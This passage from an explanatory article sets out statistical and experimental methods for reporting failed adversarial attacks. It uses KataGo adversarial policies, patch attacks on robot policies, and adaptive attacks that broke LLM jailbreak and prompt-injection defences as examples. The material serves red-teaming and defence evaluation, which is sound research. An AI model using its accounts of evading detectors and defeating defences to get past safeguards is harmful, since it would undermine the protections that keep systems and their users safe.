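The right-hand column uses a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs. It works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ when $q$ is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

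A researcher can also use the formula to plan an experiment. Claiming that fewer than 10% of searches would succeed requires 29 failures in a row, and claiming fewer than 1% requires 299. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% with 90% confidence. One case of hearing loss would invalidate that conclusion, just as one successful search would invalidate a claim about an attack. The researcher would then need an ordinary interval, such as Clopper–Pearson.

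The formula applies to independent runs, and its limit covers only the factors that were randomly redrawn for each run. Sahu and Pandey's retracted result of 0 out of 14 came from only four training attempts, and using four in the formula instead of 14 raises the limit from 19% to 53%.

### One attack tested a thousand times

More rollouts with a finished patch tighten only the limit on that patch's success rate. If one patch fails in all 1,000 rollouts, its success rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the researcher has still run only one search, so the share of searches that would find a working patch could be as high as 95%.

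In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to attack KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The same opponent lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

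The team then ran the same training method against the protected version. The new opponent won all 1,048 test games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and 95.7% when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It used a different trick, luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

Adam Gleave later recalled that the team had begun to doubt whether the method could beat the protected program, and had considered cancelling that second attempt. They let it continue because they had some idle graphics processors. A few days later, the opponent found a strategy that worked and its win rate rose sharply.

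If they had cancelled it, they would have had one failed run and a limit of 95%. They would also have had to report how long the run lasted. The first opponent took 20 days on one graphics processor, while the second took 2,223, although part of that went into beating stronger versions of KataGo. A failure after 20 days, or even 200, would have applied only to that budget.

### A difference too small to matter

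Most failed attacks have some measured effect. For example, the robot may fail slightly more often with the patch than with a harmless one, but a test gives a p-value above 0.05. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, point out that this can happen either because there is no meaningful difference or because the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one. According to a University of Oxford summary, about 50% of papers and conference presentations treat such results as "no effect".

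Equivalence testing instead checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, such as 10 percentage points. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of +10 points or more, and another checks whether they rule out an effect of −10 points or less. If each test uses a 5% significance level, both pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. For a failed attack, only the upper end of the interval matters, because a patch that helps the robot has also failed.

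In each row of this invented example, the optimised patches raise the failure rate 4 points more than harmless ones do. The standard deviation between runs is 10 points.

| Runs | 90% interval | p-value for no difference | Conclusion with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.5 to 13.5 points | 0.42 | Inconclusive |
| 20 | 0.1 to 7.9 points | 0.09 | Effect smaller than the margin |
| 40 | 1.3 to 6.7 points | 0.02 | Real effect, but smaller than the margin |

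In an ordinary test, the five-run experiment has the highest p-value, so it looks like the clearest failure. A researcher who wanted to report "no effect" would therefore do best to run as few searches as possible. Equivalence testing removes that incentive because a small experiment usually gives an inconclusive result.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, someone whose interval ends at 7.9 points could call 8 points negligible. The margin should also suit the task. If a robot normally drops one bowl in a hundred, a researcher using a 10-point margin would dismiss an attack that makes it drop nearly eleven.

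### Checks that make a failure informative

An attack can fail because of a bug, even if the victim isn't robust. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attacks very often fail only because researchers made a correctable error in applying them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe such an error in an attack that makes a language model answer requests it should refuse. Mishandling one kind of blank space cut the attack's success rate by 28%, and the error was hard to spot because the spaces don't show in printed text. Even among reasonable set-ups without this error, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

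The most useful check is a positive control, in which the same attack is run on a victim that should be easy to beat. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a model that others have already broken or one built to be weak. For a defended policy, the obvious choice is the same policy with the defence removed. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended policy isn't evidence that the defence works.

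The search must also run long enough to converge. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps, checking that doubling the steps does not improve it, and starting from at least ten random points. Attacks on image classifiers often converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some have needed a million.

When a search for an attack levels off, more steps probably won't help that run, but another run could still do better. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), one opponent levelled off at a 4% win rate against a defended version of KataGo. Another opponent, which had started from a different network, won 42% of its games against the same version, even though KataGo was searching 16 times as many positions per move.

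Researchers can guard against this by trying several attacks that really differ in kind. Carlini and colleagues advise including attacks that don't use the network's gradients (the slopes that show how a small change in the input changes the output), because a defence can disrupt the gradients without removing the weakness. They also advise recording, for each input, whether any attack succeeded. If two attacks each succeed from 40% of start states, together they could succeed from up to 80%.

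Comparing attacks can expose a faulty one. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step within the same limit. Carlini and colleagues warn that if it does worse, the many-step attack often contains a mistake. An attack that uses gradients should also outperform one that doesn't use them, and if it does not, researchers can often improve it.

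Success should also rise with the perturbation budget, and reach 100% when the attacker can change anything. This check applies only if a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. A 5-centimetre sphere can't reproduce the effect of a 3-centimetre one, so the weaker effect of Yang and colleagues' largest sphere is not by itself evidence of an error.

The program that counts successes also needs testing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a medical trial finds none. For the kitchen task, the researcher could replay recordings in which the bowl clearly lands in the sink and confirm that the program counts each one.

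Finally, the victim has to work normally when nobody attacks it. A robot that never moves would pass every test against the targeted attack that tries to make it drop a bowl in the sink. Wang, Xu and Li report that OpenVLA completed 79% of clean rollouts on the Spatial suite with their defence and 78% without it. The protected KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, so the new rule weakened it only slightly.

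Examining individual failures can suggest why an attack failed. Iranmanesh and Liu examined the 19 episodes in which their stickers did not lead the robot to the wrong object. They found that the robot behaved exactly as it had without the sticker, and that the sticker never scored high enough for the robot to recognise it as the wanted object. They conclude that viewing angle, occlusion and how much of the sticker was visible were the main limits on the attack. That is plausible, but they could test it by moving the stickers into clear view in those 19 episodes and rerunning the attack.

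### Defences that fell to stronger attacks

A paper that proposes a defence depends on failed attacks for its main result. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because a defence succeeds only if no attack can get past it. They argue that researchers must therefore try to break their own defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that defence. They consider testing only with existing attacks to be "of very limited utility".

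*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how many defences for image classifiers and similar models have failed such tests. Adaptive attacks evaded all ten detectors in one early evaluation, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and all thirteen in an evaluation of defences from 2018 to 2020. The seven from the conference had obscured the gradients that attacks follow without fixing the underlying weakness.

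These totals don't give the failure rate of defences in general, because evaluators may choose the ones that look easiest to break. Most defences never get a second test. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

More recent defences have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adaptive attacks in a 2025 evaluation succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of eight published defences meant to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads.

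In Go, Tseng and colleagues tested a version of KataGo that had been trained on positions from the ring attack. The original opponent won 0% of games against it. After further training against this version, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, the opponent won 92% of games.

Another defence trained KataGo and its opponent in turn for nine rounds. In three rounds the opponent did relatively badly, which could have made those versions of KataGo look safer. Tseng and colleagues think those versions were no more robust than the final one, and that their opponents had become stuck during training.

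Wang, Xu and Li tested their own robot defence with adaptive attacks. The defence compares the arm's position according to its joint sensors with its apparent position in the policy's processing of the camera image. If the two disagree, it masks the suspicious parts of the image. To adapt the attack, they added the detector's score to the quantity that the patch search minimises. With little weight on this score, the patches disrupted the robot but were easy to detect. Increasing the weight made them harder to detect, but they then did little more harm than random noise.

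This is much better evidence than a test with existing patches alone. But both adaptive attacks were variants of one older method, tested on one policy and one suite. The paper doesn't report a number of searches, an interval or a margin for the comparison with random noise, so readers can't tell how likely another search is to find a patch that is both harmful and hard to detect. The search also targeted only the detector, but an attacker might accept being detected and look for a patch that still works after the masking.

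Wang, Xu and Li limit their conclusion to the adaptive attacks they evaluated. They also say that the defence does not cover attacks that change how the policy sees objects while leaving its view of the robot intact.

Failed attacks cannot show that no attack within a budget works, however many are tried. The limit after $k$ failures applies only to repeated runs of one method. It can't be extended to all possible attacks, because nobody can draw a random sample from them. Testing random changes doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

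For some networks, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the output. Carlini and colleagues note that these proofs generally cover only a specific set of inputs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, proofs based on one common technique typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice. A printed patch on a kitchen counter is far outside that range.

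### Failures that nobody publishes

Many failed attacks are never published. In slides on equivalence testing, Fitzgerald (2024) cites studies showing that researchers rate null results as lower in quality and harder to publish, and that many null results go unpublished. If ten laboratories each run one search with a method that works 40% of the time, about four will succeed. If only those publish, the method will appear to work every time.

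The incentive is reversed in defence papers. A failed attack supports the paper's claim, so researchers have less reason to keep looking for a stronger attack. Readers can therefore overestimate attack success from attack papers and underestimate it from defence papers.

Preregistration reduces this problem. Before the experiment, the researchers publish a dated plan that states the victims, the number of runs, the budget for each run, the definition of success, the margin and the rules for excluding runs. If they want to be able to stop early, the plan also has to specify a sequential test. Readers can then see whether any runs are missing or the margin has changed. A plan does not guarantee that the researchers will publish the results, but some journals accept papers based on the plan, before anyone knows the outcome.

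Researchers can still go beyond the plan, as long as they report the planned result and the extension separately. If the KataGo team had planned to stop after a fixed number of days, they could have reported that the attack failed within that time and succeeded later. The later success would still have proved that the attack exists.

It also helps to record what people expect. Gleave recalled that before the project, about half of the people who commented thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness in KataGo, while the other half thought one obviously existed and wasn't worth demonstrating. He later wished he had run a survey to measure how much the result changed people's minds.

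### A template for reporting failures

The table applies a template to an invented failure in the kitchen.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Knows the policy's weights and may place one patch up to 3 cm wide |
| Success of a run | The patch makes the robot fail in at least half of 100 rollouts |
| Victim | One released copy, with its exact version; fails in 6% of clean rollouts |
| Budget | 8,000 steps per search; doubling this in two runs changed the failure rate by less than 1 point |
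| Every run | Eleven searches, with the seed and outcome of each |
| Exclusions | One search, which a hardware fault ended before it produced a patch |
| Controls | A harmless patch from the same start states; the same search succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on a policy known to be weak |
| Extra failures compared with the harmless patch | −3, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6 points |
| Intervals | 0 of 10 runs succeeded, so the upper limit is 26%; average effect 1.5 points, 90% interval −0.1 to 3.1, margin 10 |
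| Scope | Larger patches, other attack methods and retrained copies not tested |

Listing the excluded run lets readers check how much it could change the result. If that run had succeeded, the result would have been 1 success in 11 runs, and the upper limit would have risen from 26% to 36%.

Some papers already report much of this. *PASA-KV* lists in an appendix the exact version of each policy, the origin of each patch, the number of trials behind each result and the complete rankings. It also reports where its defence failed and states that its evaluation did not include adaptive attacks.

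A weak report of the kitchen result would be "The attack had no significant effect (p = 0.11), so the policy is robust to adversarial patches."

A sound report of the same result would be: "We ran ten independent searches of 8,000 steps each against one released copy of the policy. None produced a patch of up to 3 cm that made the robot fail in at least half of its rollouts. With 95% confidence, fewer than 26% of such searches would succeed. The failure rate averaged 1.5 percentage points higher with these patches than with a harmless patch (90% interval −0.1 to 3.1), within the 10-point margin we set in advance. The same search succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on a policy known to be weak. We excluded one search that a hardware fault interrupted, and we did not test larger patches, other attack methods or retrained copies."
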